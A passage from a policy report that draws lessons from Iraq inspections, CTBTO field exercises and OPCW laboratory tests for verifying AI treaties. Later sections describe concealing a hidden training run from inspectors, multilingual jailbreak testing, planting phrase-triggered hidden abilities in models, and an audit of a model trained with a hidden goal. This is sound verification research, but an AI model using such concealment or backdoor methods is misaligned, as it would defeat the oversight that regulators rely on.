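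The people who ran UNSCOM have therefore confirmed both the two-way intelligence work and the inspectors' reporting to their own governments. The allegation of hidden American equipment is serious, but nobody in charge of UNSCOM confirmed it from direct knowledge. An AI secretariat could reduce reporting home by employing its inspectors, but that would not stop a member state from hiding an extra circuit in equipment it supplied. If one member state supplied the trusted computers on which inspectors repeat training runs, other members would need to be able to take some of them apart.

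The scandal cannot have caused Iraq's refusal to cooperate. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, expelled the American ones in late 1997, and suspended disarmament inspections on 5 August 1998, before Ritter resigned. It wanted to protect what it was hiding and to end sanctions. But UNSCOM's staffing gave Iraq a plausible excuse and made it easier for France, Russia and China, which already wanted to end the confrontation, to abandon the commission. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, after the inspectors withdrew, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

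### UNMOVIC's employees and its roster

The Security Council created UNMOVIC in resolution 1284 of December 1999, and Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA for 16 years, became its chairman. His organisational plan, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), reversed UNSCOM's approach to staffing. The UN would pay the staff, who would be subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter. Cost-free experts could still serve, but only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

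About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. The remaining staff on government contracts could apply for UN posts but had no right to one. The plan acknowledged that knowledge had been lost. According to the Washington Institute, some Council members also pressed Blix to keep experienced arms controllers out to placate Iraq, but he resisted.

UNMOVIC planned a core staff of only 40 in New York and a six-week training programme, the Acronym Institute reported. Everyone else would come from a roster of people who had passed the training, and would get a UN contract when called up. The courses covered weapons technology, related civilian industry, monitoring methods, safety, national sensitivities and how to handle hostile situations. The second course, held in late 2000, was due to add 49 people to the roster, according to UNMOVIC (2000). Lecturers worked unpaid,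 France provided facilities, and UNMOVIC asked governments to suggest candidates for the third course. The roster eventually exceeded 300 people, according to SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*.

Governments therefore still helped to find the inspectors but no longer controlled them. When a British MP asked in October 2002 how many Britons worked for UNMOVIC, the government could only say that it knew of seven and that UNMOVIC did not have to inform it (Hansard, 2002). The change may have been smaller in practice, because people on the roster usually had other employers to return to.

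UNMOVIC also changed how it handled intelligence. Governments could give information only to Blix and to one specialised office, whose head assessed it and shared sensitive items only with people Blix named. Information could flow only from governments to UNMOVIC, a rule that the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* links to the allegations of January 1999. UNMOVIC could still ask providers to clarify something and tell them what would be useful. Such requests reveal where inspectors are looking, so the rule reduced the exchange of information but did not end it.

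Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, or about six and a half a day. Blix told the Council in February that more than 250 staff from 60 countries were in Iraq, about 100 of them UNMOVIC inspectors. If 100 inspectors were there for the whole period, each inspection took about 15 person-days, including rest and office work. The estimate for visits to data centres assumed 16 person-days, which looks reasonable for a large inspection effort.

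### Paying with Iraqi oil

UNSCOM began without a secure income because the Council kept it off the regular UN budget and relied on voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekéus says this was meant to stop the General Assembly from interfering in decisions such as whom to send. Ritter said Ekéus travelled the world to raise money, mostly from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Britain and Japan, and staff called it Operation Tin Cup. The United States also paid for the U-2 flights and Gateway separately from its UN dues, spending tens of millions of dollars a year by Ritter's estimate.

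The oil-for-food programme, which started in December 1996, solved the inspection commission's funding problem. Iraq could sell oil, and the UN held the proceeds in an account it controlled. Most of the money paid for food, medicine and war compensation, and 0.8% went to the commission. When sales were capped at about $5.2 billion every six months, that share was worth up to $42 million per six-month period. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil over the whole programme, and 0.8% of that is about $510 million.

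UNMOVIC inherited this share, and its account kept growing for almost three years while Iraq refused to admit the inspectors. The Council released a large part of the balance to Iraq in 2005. Iraq received the rest, about $60 million, when resolution 1762 closed UNMOVIC in June 2007.

Iraq paid for its own inspection but could not withhold money from the inspectors alone. It could stop exporting oil, as it briefly did in 2002, but it would then lose far more than the inspectors' 0.8% share. A levy on AI computing could use the same fixed share and separate account but not the same coercion, because the UN controlled Iraq's oil income only after a military defeat and under sanctions that the Security Council enforced. The surplus also shows a drawback of tying the inspectors' income to oil sales, which kept rising when there were no inspections to pay for.

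UNSCOM kept borrowing staff from governments even after its funding was secure. From the end of 1996 it could have afforded the salary of Scott Ritter, one of its inspectors, many times over, yet the Pentagon was still paying him when he resigned in 1998. An AI secretariat with ample income from a levy could become just as dependent on governments if its personnel rules made it easier to borrow staff than to hire them.

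### Which commission was right

UNMOVIC found a few empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents, and missiles that flew further than the permitted 150 km. It had supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles by the time its inspectors left. In June 2003 Blix reported that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes, nor any significant quantity of banned items. He had also said repeatedly that Iraq had failed to account for old stocks, and that he could not assume they no longer existed.

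The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search after the invasion, largely confirmed his finding in 2004. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, wrote its main report. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the group found no sign that Iraq had resumed making them. Later searches turned up some degraded chemical munitions from before 1991.

UNSCOM's veterans had expected Iraq to still have weapons. Ritter said in October 1998 that there was very good intelligence about where they were. Butler told Scoblic that he felt certain Iraq had resumed making chemical and biological agents. Both were wrong about what was left, as were most intelligence services, though UNSCOM had been right about the large hidden programmes of the early 1990s. Its inspectors had caught Iraq lying so often that they took further evasion as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

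UNSCOM faced a harder test than UNMOVIC and passed much of it. Even a poor search would have found no stockpiles in 2003, because there were none to find, so UNMOVIC's result is weak evidence of how well its inspectors could detect cheating. The over-range missiles are also weak evidence, since Iraq itself had declared test flights beyond 150 km. Blix deserves credit for more careful reporting.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
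|---|---|---|
| Time in Iraq | About seven and a half years | 16 weeks |
| Access | Iraq often delayed or blocked teams | Almost always immediate |
| Security Council | United at first, badly split by 1998 | United on inspections in November 2002, split over war by March 2003 |
| Knowledge at the start | Iraq's false declarations and some foreign intelligence | UNSCOM's archive and some of its former staff |
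| What Iraq was hiding | Large stocks and whole programmes, at first | No stockpiles |

Most of these differences favoured UNMOVIC. It got good access because American troops were gathering nearby, not because of who paid its inspectors. Earlier inspectors had already seen all but 88 of the 411 sites it visited. The exception was its lack of time, since with another few months it might have settled many of the open questions about old stocks.

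A change of chairman makes the comparison harder still. UNSCOM borrowed its staff under both Ekéus and Butler, but its standing collapsed mostly under Butler. Ritter blamed Butler, but Ekéus had approved much of the intelligence cooperation that later caused trouble, and Butler told Scoblic that he had reduced it. The Washington Institute attributed UNSCOM's weakness to shaky political support, which would have damaged any inspectorate.

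The IAEA's team in Iraq in the 1990s is a third case for comparison, because it worked in the same years as UNSCOM and met the same obstruction. It belonged to a permanent agency with its own employees, but it also used weapons experts from the nuclear powers and depended on UNSCOM to designate undeclared sites. Ritter had reason to favour UNSCOM, his own organisation, yet he rated only its missile team as comparable to the IAEA's team. He described the IAEA's inspectors as focused, professional and technically sound, but said UNSCOM staff distrusted the agency's handling of secrets. No spying scandal like UNSCOM's ended the IAEA's role, and the agency resumed inspections in 2002 under its own name.

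Iraq therefore provides fairly good evidence that employed inspectors can do excellent work when a permanent body already has the skills, and that borrowed inspectors can do it sooner when no such body has them. A new AI secretariat would start much as UNSCOM did, with no archive and most of the experts in a few countries. It would probably be safest to borrow model testers for the first missions on short contracts of its own, refuse to exchange intelligence from the start, and begin training employees immediately. UNSCOM neglected to train employees for eight years, and by the time its successor began recruiting, most of the people who knew Iraq's weapons programmes best had gone.

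## Field exercises and training courses for inspectors

The two Iraq commissions had to learn much of their work while doing it, whereas the CTBTO has prepared inspectors for almost 30 years without being able to send them on a real inspection. The treaty it would verify bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it. After that, a member that suspected a secret test could request an inspection. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council agreed, up to 40 inspectors could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres.

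The organisation practises inspections using scenarios set in fictional countries. It has held three large exercises, in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia, which are probably the best evidence of how far a team can prepare before it is needed.

### Kazakhstan, 2008

Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* describes an exercise with about 200 participants at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet test site. In the scenario, seismic stations had detected a magnitude 4.05 tremor in the old nuclear test zone of a country called Arcania. Arcania blamed an earthquake, and its rival Fiducia asked for an inspection. Wang Jun led the 40 inspectors, and John Walker, a British expert, led the team playing the Arcanian officials who received them.

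The inspection lasted 23 days, with field work on 17 of them. The CTBTO spent about $6 million. The European Union gave another €672,000, and eight states contributed equipment.

Basic equipment caused much of the trouble. Impurities in the local diesel stopped the modern generators and left the camp without power, while the Kazakh generators ran normally. Bad weather also delayed the first flight over the area by several days, there were hardly any roads, and the hosts allowed only six hours of field work a day for safety reasons.

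The inspectors spotted most of the clues that the organisers had planted, including an orange trailer, a scraped patch of ground and a new concrete cover on a borehole. But they couldn't tell whether these formed a pattern, so they refused to rule out parts of the search area in their first report. In the scenario, Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when a genuine earthquake struck. Wang called this "very dubious" because the treaty doesn't ban preparations. Walker replied that a real team might also find nothing, and would still have to examine every suspicious feature.

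Reviews of the exercise identified weak areas, including the sampling of radioactive gases, health and safety, and data flow. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* found that the CTBTO's inspection division lacked the expertise to develop key parts of the system, and suggested more staff or cost-free experts. The exercise therefore exposed a staffing gap that would otherwise have appeared during a real crisis.

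### Jordan, 2014

Between its large exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, the CTBTO rehearsed the phases of an inspection separately. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) describes these build-up exercises. In April 2012 staff practised launching an inspection. In September more than 90 people practised arriving and leaving, with 65 tonnes of equipment and 17 tents. A third exercise, on the search, was due in mid-2013, which would leave about 18 months to correct faults before the Jordan exercise. Participants saw considerable progress in logistics and planning since Kazakhstan, but thought that health and safety and equipment checks at the base still needed work.

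In the Jordanian scenario, a country called Alluvia suspected its neighbour Maridia of a secret nuclear test (Physics Today, *The search for an underground nuclear test*, 2015). The exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014, after four years of preparation, with more than 200 experts (IPS, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). Four research fellows, writing in a collection published by the CTBTO (2026), put its cost at $10.3 million and say it used 15 of the treaty's 17 permitted inspection techniques, compared with eight in Kazakhstan. This time the planted evidence pointed to an explosion.

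The logistics had improved, partly because inspectors could now use equipment straight from its shipping containers. The faults that the fellows list are mostly of other kinds:

- the team underestimated how long it would take to reach places within the area
- it needed permission from landowners to install instruments, which caused delays
- rodents damaged cables, and data were lost
- one inspector took a sample before asking the host's permission
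- the leader of the inspected state's team found the data processing hard to follow

Expert observers thought the inspectors could have ruled out some locations by studying their data more thoroughly, and that more sampling might have led them sooner to iodine-131, a radioactive trace of a recent explosion. Inspectors in Kazakhstan had also found it hard to decide where to stop looking. Money and rehearsal seem to have improved the camp faster than the analysis. An inspection of a data centre would need little camp equipment but would produce very large logs, so an AI secretariat should expect most of its difficulties to be in analysis.

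Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the exercise had shown it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". One success in an area the organisers had chosen can't support that claim. Walker, who led the evaluation, was more careful, telling IPS that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had improved on the one in 2008. He knew the subject well, but he had also played a leading part in the earlier exercise and helped run the 2012 workshop. A new inspectorate would do better to include evaluators who took no part in its preparations.

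### Namibia, 2026

The third exercise comes twelve years after the second. Sri Lanka had agreed to host it in 2025 but withdrew, citing domestic priorities, and Namibia took its place. The exercise runs from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries are taking part, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Chernenko's interview with the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd. One group plays the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the states that asked for the inspection.

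An international group of experts wrote the scenario and planted the physical evidence. The exercise uses artificial data and no nuclear material, but the area has naturally uranium-rich soil and the Rössing uranium mine (Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026)). The inspectors therefore have to distinguish planted clues from real radiation and ordinary industry.

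| | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Namibia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 23-day inspection | Five weeks | Six weeks |
| Participants | About 200 | Over 200 | About 250 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Search area | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| Cost | About $6 million | $10.3 million | N$150 million (roughly $8–10 million) |
| Answer | Test preparations, no explosion | Evidence of an explosion | Not yet public |

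*N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) is the source for the cost and search area of the Namibian exercise. Outside evaluators are taking part, but they can't judge the exercise as a whole until it ends. No one yet knows whether twelve years of preparation have improved the analysis.

### Keeping a roster in practice

The CTBTO will have no standing inspectorate, because the treaty's negotiators expected inspections to be rare. Its director-general would choose a team from a roster of people nominated by states. The CTBTO calls them surrogate inspectors until the treaty enters into force. A database helps the CTBTO put a team together quickly.

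Training moves from courses to increasingly large exercises. Trainees usually take an introductory course and then specialised ones in inspection techniques. Directed exercises test particular parts of an inspection, a build-up exercise combines several of them, and the large exercise tests nearly everything. Before the large exercise in Namibia, the CTBTO held directed exercises in 2023 and a build-up exercise in Hungary in 2024. The search area in Hungary was 382 square kilometres, according to Scoop. Afterwards, 76 experts from 41 states spent five days in Vienna discussing what had gone wrong and how to fix it (CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action*).

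UNMOVIC's courses and the IAEA's introductory course lead to real inspections, where people go on learning, but CTBTO inspectors have only exercises. Someone who attended every day of the Kazakhstan field work and the Jordan exercise would have had at most 54 days of practice in six years, about as many as an average IAEA inspector gets in one year. The gap between the Jordan exercise and the next large one, in Namibia, is 12 years. The CTBTO fellows want regular build-up exercises, without long breaks, so that inspectors keep their expertise.

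Inspectors on the roster probably lose some skills faster than others. A seismologist measures earthquakes at work and stays good at it, but ordinary jobs offer much less practice in negotiating access, guarding evidence or agreeing on a finding with strangers from 20 countries. Exercises therefore matter most for these skills.

Large field exercises are an expensive way to train inspectors. The total cost divided among 40 inspectors was $150,000 each in Kazakhstan and about $258,000 each in Jordan, both more than a P-4's starting annual salary in Vienna. These figures overstate the cost of training, because the money also paid for testing equipment and procedures. An AI secretariat that visited hundreds of data centres a year could train most of its inspectors on ordinary visits. It would need an on-call roster mainly for challenge inspections and specialist model testing.

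Nationality rules could make the inspector roster hard to fill. The test-ban treaty's protocol excludes nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from the team. If an AI treaty copied this rule, an American request to inspect a Chinese site would disqualify American and Chinese engineers, who are probably most of the people able to do the work. The secretariat would have to train enough specialists from other countries in advance, and regular exercises would be one of the few ways to do it.

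Rival states can practise inspections together on paper before a secretariat exists. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes a week in October 1998 when American and Russian experts met in Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons city, to work through a fictional inspection. A similar exercise on data centres would need a scenario, a meeting room and a few willing experts from each side.

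### Inspecting something without seeing it

Data-centre operators will want to keep model weights and customers' data from inspectors. Britain and Norway have worked on a harder version of this problem. In 2007 they began to study how a state without nuclear weapons could check that another state had dismantled a warhead. Britain could not show Norway a warhead's design, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

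In June 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed such an inspection in Norway with the roles reversed. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The hosts escorted the inspectors and kept sensitive details out of sight, while the inspectors used seals and radiation measurements to satisfy themselves that nobody had swapped or removed the object.

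The two countries also designed an instrument called an information barrier. A detector inside a closed box measures the object's radiation, and the box compares the result with an agreed standard and shows a green or red light, so the inspectors never see the measurement. The hosts have to trust that the box leaks nothing, and the inspectors that the hosts haven't rigged it. Designing the box jointly helps with both, as does building several identical copies and letting the inspectors take some apart.

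A green light means that the object meets the standard, but it can't prove that the object was a real warhead. The trusted machine on which inspectors repeat part of a training run would be the AI equivalent if it reported only whether the result matched. A match would show that the operator did the declared work but not that the declaration was complete, so inspectors would still need to count chips and compare power use with the log.

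### How to run a mock data-centre inspection

No government appears to have held a mock inspection of a data centre, but one would be easier to make realistic than a nuclear exercise. The organisers of a nuclear exercise in Kazakhstan had to invent sample results because, as the treaty expert Malcolm Coxhead put it, "we can't let one off for real!" A small training run is harmless and legal, so the host team in an AI exercise could carry one out as the violation.

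1. The organisers rent about 1,000 chips for two weeks. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, this costs roughly $0.7 million to $1 million.
2. A control team draws lots to decide whether the host will cheat. If it will, the host secretly trains a model on some of the chips and records the work as answering customers' questions.
3. The host team, made up of engineers who run such systems for a living, hands over a chip register, power records and a log of every job. It earns a bonus if the inspectors miss the hidden run. It also has a code word to protect, which the control team has stored alongside the model's weights.
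4. About eight inspectors spend four days on site. They check serial numbers, compare power use and network traffic with the log, and repeat randomly chosen jobs on a trusted machine that reports only whether the results match.
5. The inspectors write down what they think happened, how sure they are and why, before anyone tells them the answer.

If the hidden run accounts for 5% of the entries in the log, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. Researchers have begun to test whether repeating the job would then expose the lie. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of a trusted copy that used the same random seed. Within 300 tokens (word fragments) of output, they could detect almost without error that someone had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. But this was a laboratory test on a finished model,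 and it does not yet show that inspectors could expose a disguised training run.

The score should reflect how many hidden runs the inspectors found, how many honest hosts they wrongly accused, and whether they learned the code word. The team should lose points for false accusations, since inspectors who accused everyone would catch every cheat. The control team can add a few harmless anomalies, such as a burst of traffic from a backup. It should also decide beforehand whether preparing a forbidden run counts as a violation, which would avoid the argument between Wang and Walker.

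A single exercise is weak evidence of how often inspectors would succeed. The Kazakhstan exercise had no explosion and the Jordan exercise had one, so a team guessing by coin toss would have had a one-in-four chance of being right both times. If a data-centre team found the hidden run in ten exercises out of ten, the organisers could be 95% confident only that its detection rate was above 74%. To show a rate above 90% with the same confidence, it would need 29 successes in a row. If 29 honest runs were mixed in and each run took two days, the chips would cost about $5.6 million to $8.4 million. That is less than the Jordan exercise cost, but it excludes staff.

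The main constraint is finding people to play the host team that tries to cheat. A clumsy team would give the inspectors false confidence, so its members need to be as good as the engineers at a leading AI company. Such engineers may refuse to work for a UN salary for three years but agree to spend two weeks trying to fool an inspector, and some of them might later join the roster. The exercise would also be far smaller than the sites that matter most, where 1,000 chips would be a small part of the total.

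### When the host refuses

Conflict in an exercise is at least partly scripted. In Kazakhstan, Walker closed off a small site and then limited where the inspectors could go around it, telling them to "take it or leave it". Wang said the treaty didn't allow this and announced his team would leave. They settled on an extra flight over the site with radiation detectors. Both men had a strong reason to compromise, since the exercise would otherwise have ended a week early and wasted much of the money. Iraq's government had no such reason, and it hid a biological weapons programme for four years.

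Exercises can teach inspectors what to say when a host refuses, what to record and whom to telephone, but they can't show whether a host with something to lose would back down. They also don't test whether states would authorise the inspection, since the organisers simulated the executive council's decisions in the 2012 build-up. For an AI treaty, that vote might be the hardest step, particularly if the site belonged to one of the two largest contributors.

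Inspectors met some real, unplanned resistance during the exercises. Kazakhstan's officials refused to let them take soil samples, and Jordanian landowners wanted to be asked first. An AI exercise in a working commercial data centre would meet similar objections from lawyers, insurers and customers, so it would be a better rehearsal than one in an empty hall.

Joint exercises can keep technical contact going between governments that disagree. Russian experts are working in Namibia although Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, and in 2008 China lent its expertise and donated a new gas detector without having ratified the treaty. Tibor Tóth, who ran the CTBTO at the time, hoped the Kazakhstan exercise would help persuade the nine states whose ratification was still missing, but in 2026 the number is again nine.

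## Blind tests of treaty laboratories, and testing facilities for AI

Field exercises test a whole inspection, but the CTBTO has held only three large ones in 18 years. The OPCW tests laboratories twice a year by sending them samples whose contents only the organisers know. It sends real samples only to laboratories that consistently get the right answers, so it can rely on laboratories belonging to governments that distrust each other. An AI secretariat might use national test facilities in the same way, because it would struggle to employ enough model testers of its own.

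### How a laboratory earns designation

The OPCW has its own small laboratory, with 13 posts in its 2025 budget plan. For most off-site analysis it relies on designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that its director-general has certified. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (2014), by Konopski, Liu and colleagues, some of whom worked for the OPCW, describes the test that leads to certification.

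1. A designated laboratory prepares the samples, usually one each of soil, water and an extract from a wiped surface. It adds between four and nine chemicals linked to chemical weapons, and often a lot of irrelevant material as well. In a test in 2000 the soil was full of fuel oil.
2. Every participant receives the samples together with blanks, which are the same soil, water or extract without the added chemicals.
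3. Participants have 15 days to report what they found. They must identify each chemical by at least two techniques that agree, and supply the measurements as proof.
4. A second designated laboratory evaluates the reports. Participants then have two weeks to comment before the OPCW publishes the ratings.

The OPCW's own laboratory also analysed the samples in 2000, to understand where the difficulties lay. It excluded its senior chemist from the analysis because he had watched the samples being prepared.

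A laboratory gets an A if it proves the presence of every added chemical, and a B if it misses only one. It gets a C if it proves more than it misses, and a D if it proves fewer than half. It automatically gets an F if it reports a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, however good the rest of the report is. A late report also fails.

To be designated, a laboratory must have outside accreditation of its quality system and have taken at least three of the last five tests. Its last three results must be three As, or two As and a B. To keep its designation, it must take part in a test at least once a year. Preparing the samples or evaluating the reports counts as taking part and earns an A if done well, although neither job tests whether the laboratory can still find an unknown chemical.

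After a bad result, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation, and either way it stops sending the laboratory real samples. A laboratory that made an error must explain the cause in writing before it can enter the next test. Under these rules, the OPCW will sometimes suspend good laboratories. A laboratory that earns an A 80% of the time and a B 15% of the time has only an 80% chance of meeting the standard over any three tests. A secretariat therefore has to designate more laboratories than it needs at any one time.

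Blood and urine samples have a separate testing programme. An Australian defence scientist told Defence Connect that these samples may contain only four parts per billion of the relevant substance, hundreds of times less than the environmental samples usually contain.

### Who passes

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories, four of them suspended, in 24 countries. The 2019 list had 22 laboratories in 18 countries, and the August 2024 list had 30 laboratories in 25 countries. Algeria's laboratory has left the list since August 2024, so Africa now has none.

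The table gives regular participants' ratings in four tests (OPCW 2022, 2023, 2025, 2026). The share rated A ranged from 29% to 58%. Newcomers take the same tests as designated laboratories, so these figures understate how good the designated ones are.

| Results reported | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| March 2023 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| March 2025 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 (late report) |
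| March 2026 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the latest test, laboratories lost marks mostly for weak proof. The 25 participants each had seven chemicals to find, 175 in total, and did not get credit for 28. They failed to report five of these and reported the other 23 without enough supporting data. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it had not proved any of them. This is a sensible way to score a treaty laboratory, since the accused state will dispute the evidence as well as the conclusion.

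Laboratories in China, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States all earned an A in that test. Rival governments evidently accept the same blind test, in which a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one checked the answers. But a government that accepts the test may still reject an accusation. Russia has two designated laboratories, yet it has disputed the OPCW's findings on several poisonings.

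Suspension can last a long time. A Romanian laboratory has taken five tests since 2022 without earning an A, and it remains on the list. Only this laboratory and those in India, Japan and Poland have results that fall short of the standard, so they are presumably the four suspended. The Polish laboratory failed a test in 2021 because it reported a false positive, recovered, and then got a C in 2025.

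### Handling real samples

When inspectors bring back a real sample, the OPCW splits it and sends the parts to at least two designated laboratories. It first gives the samples new codes, according to slides from a 2026 conference of AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency. LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, written at one of the two American designated laboratories, describes a real set as three unmarked containers. One holds the sample, another a blank, and the third a control to which the OPCW has added known chemicals. If an analyst misses the chemicals in the control or finds some in the blank, the result for the real sample is unreliable.

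These checks can cause political trouble. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, in samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The OPCW replied that the result came from a control sample to which its own laboratory had added a BZ precursor. An AI secretariat that planted controls among real tests would need to disclose the practice beforehand, so that nobody could present a planted result as a suppressed finding.

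The OPCW doesn't reveal which laboratories it uses for a particular task, and all of them sign confidentiality agreements, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. However, under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that analyses real samples well can receive an A in the next test without taking it. The published ratings mark these As, so anyone can see roughly which laboratories have been handling real samples, though not which samples. Since 2023, 12 of the 29 laboratories have received at least one such A.

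Governments pay most of the cost, because they own the laboratories and employ the chemists. The OPCW's special fund for designated laboratories and laboratory equipment was to receive €313,054 in 2025, or about €10,800 for each of the 29 laboratories. The OPCW pays little because most of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, which want to be able to detect chemical weapons anyway. Many governments may want to be able to test AI models for similar reasons.

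### The nuclear laboratories

The IAEA uses its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and about two dozen others in its member states. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Seibersdorf removes information about each cloth's origin and sends parts of the set to different laboratories, which the IAEA has qualified and checks with samples of known content. The IAEA does far more of its own analysis than the OPCW does, which adds to its costs. Modernising Seibersdorf cost about €80 million.

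The CTBTO's monitoring system will have 337 facilities, its head told Chernenko. Sixteen of them are radionuclide laboratories, which more closely examine air filters that have caught suspicious radioactive particles. If a filter contains several products of nuclear fission, the CTBTO sends half of it to each of two laboratories. It certifies the laboratories, tests them every year and pays them a fee per service. The treaty lists the 16 by name, which settles who may take part but makes a weak laboratory hard to replace. The OPCW's open list seems a better model for AI, because the best testing groups in ten years may not exist yet.

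### When two laboratories make the same mistake

Suppose two laboratories each wrongly report a violation in 5% of clean samples. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those samples. The OPCW's record suggests that 5% is realistic. Three of the roughly 90 results in the table are failures for false positives, and participants in another test reported a total of seven false-positive chemicals, according to the OPCW (2022).

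But the errors are rarely independent. If two laboratories each have error rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | False accusations per 500 clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | About 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 13 |
| 1 | 5% | 25 |

Errors were also correlated in the test reported in March 2025, although there the laboratories missed a chemical rather than inventing one. The 15 designated laboratories that were regular participants failed to prove 12.5% of the chemicals on average. If their errors had been independent, two of them would both have missed a given chemical about 1.6% of the time. But eight of the 15 missed N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide, so two picked at random would both have missed it 27% of the time. Every participant that sent a report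 but didn't get an A had missed it. A second opinion is least useful on the hardest samples, where most laboratories miss the same chemical.

Shared tools can cause the same problem. Chemists in every designated laboratory can use the OPCW's database of reference measurements, which covers about 5,000 chemicals. A wrong entry could mislead all of them, so, according to the OPCW, outside experts check the data and the Executive Council approves new entries. National AI institutes also share tools, including the UK institute's testing platform and many public sets of test questions.

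Requiring two laboratories to agree also misses some real violations. If each independently detects 90% of them, both will detect only 81%. Sending disagreements to a third laboratory would raise this to 97% and produce false accusations in 0.7% of clean samples. The third laboratory would have to analyse nearly a tenth of the clean samples, which is practical for soil but less so for a test that takes a team of engineers two weeks.

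### Joint testing by AI institutes

National AI institutes have already tested the same models together through a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and China is not a member.

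The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, in 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They tested its academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They concluded that small differences in method could change the results for the same model.

For the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore led tests of two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which tried to make the models help with crime, breach privacy or copyright, or ignore their safety rules. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The institutes also disagreed about what counted as a safe answer. They used both people and another AI model to judge the answers, and the judgments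 sometimes differed. The causes included literal translations that missed the cultural meaning of a request and unclear instructions to the human judges.

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants focused on problems with testing methods instead of ranking the models, because they thought agent testing was too immature to produce reliable scores.

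The exercises helped the institutes find out why their results differed, which is a useful first step. But they were collaborations in which everyone knew which model was being tested and discussed the tasks. Nobody knew the right answer in advance either, so the institutes could not tell from a disagreement which of them was wrong.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

For a test with a known answer, the organisers have to plant a hidden ability in a model. They could train an open model to solve puzzles in an invented cipher, but only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Without the phrase, it would fail like an ordinary model. The ability should be harmless in case the test model leaks.

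An AI version of the OPCW test might use ten models with code names, some with a hidden ability and some without. Participants would have 15 days and would not know how many of each there were, so a team guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. To score, a team would have to hand over the prompts or training method that brought the ability out, and a second institute would have to reproduce the result. A team that reported an ability in a model without one would fail. Before scoring anyone, the organisers would check that somebody outside their own team could find the hidden abilities. The OPCW requires a similar check on the validity of its samples, a requirement it set out before the tests took their present form (OPCW 1997).

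In a similar experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result suggests that an evaluator who can only chat with a model should not certify it as safe.

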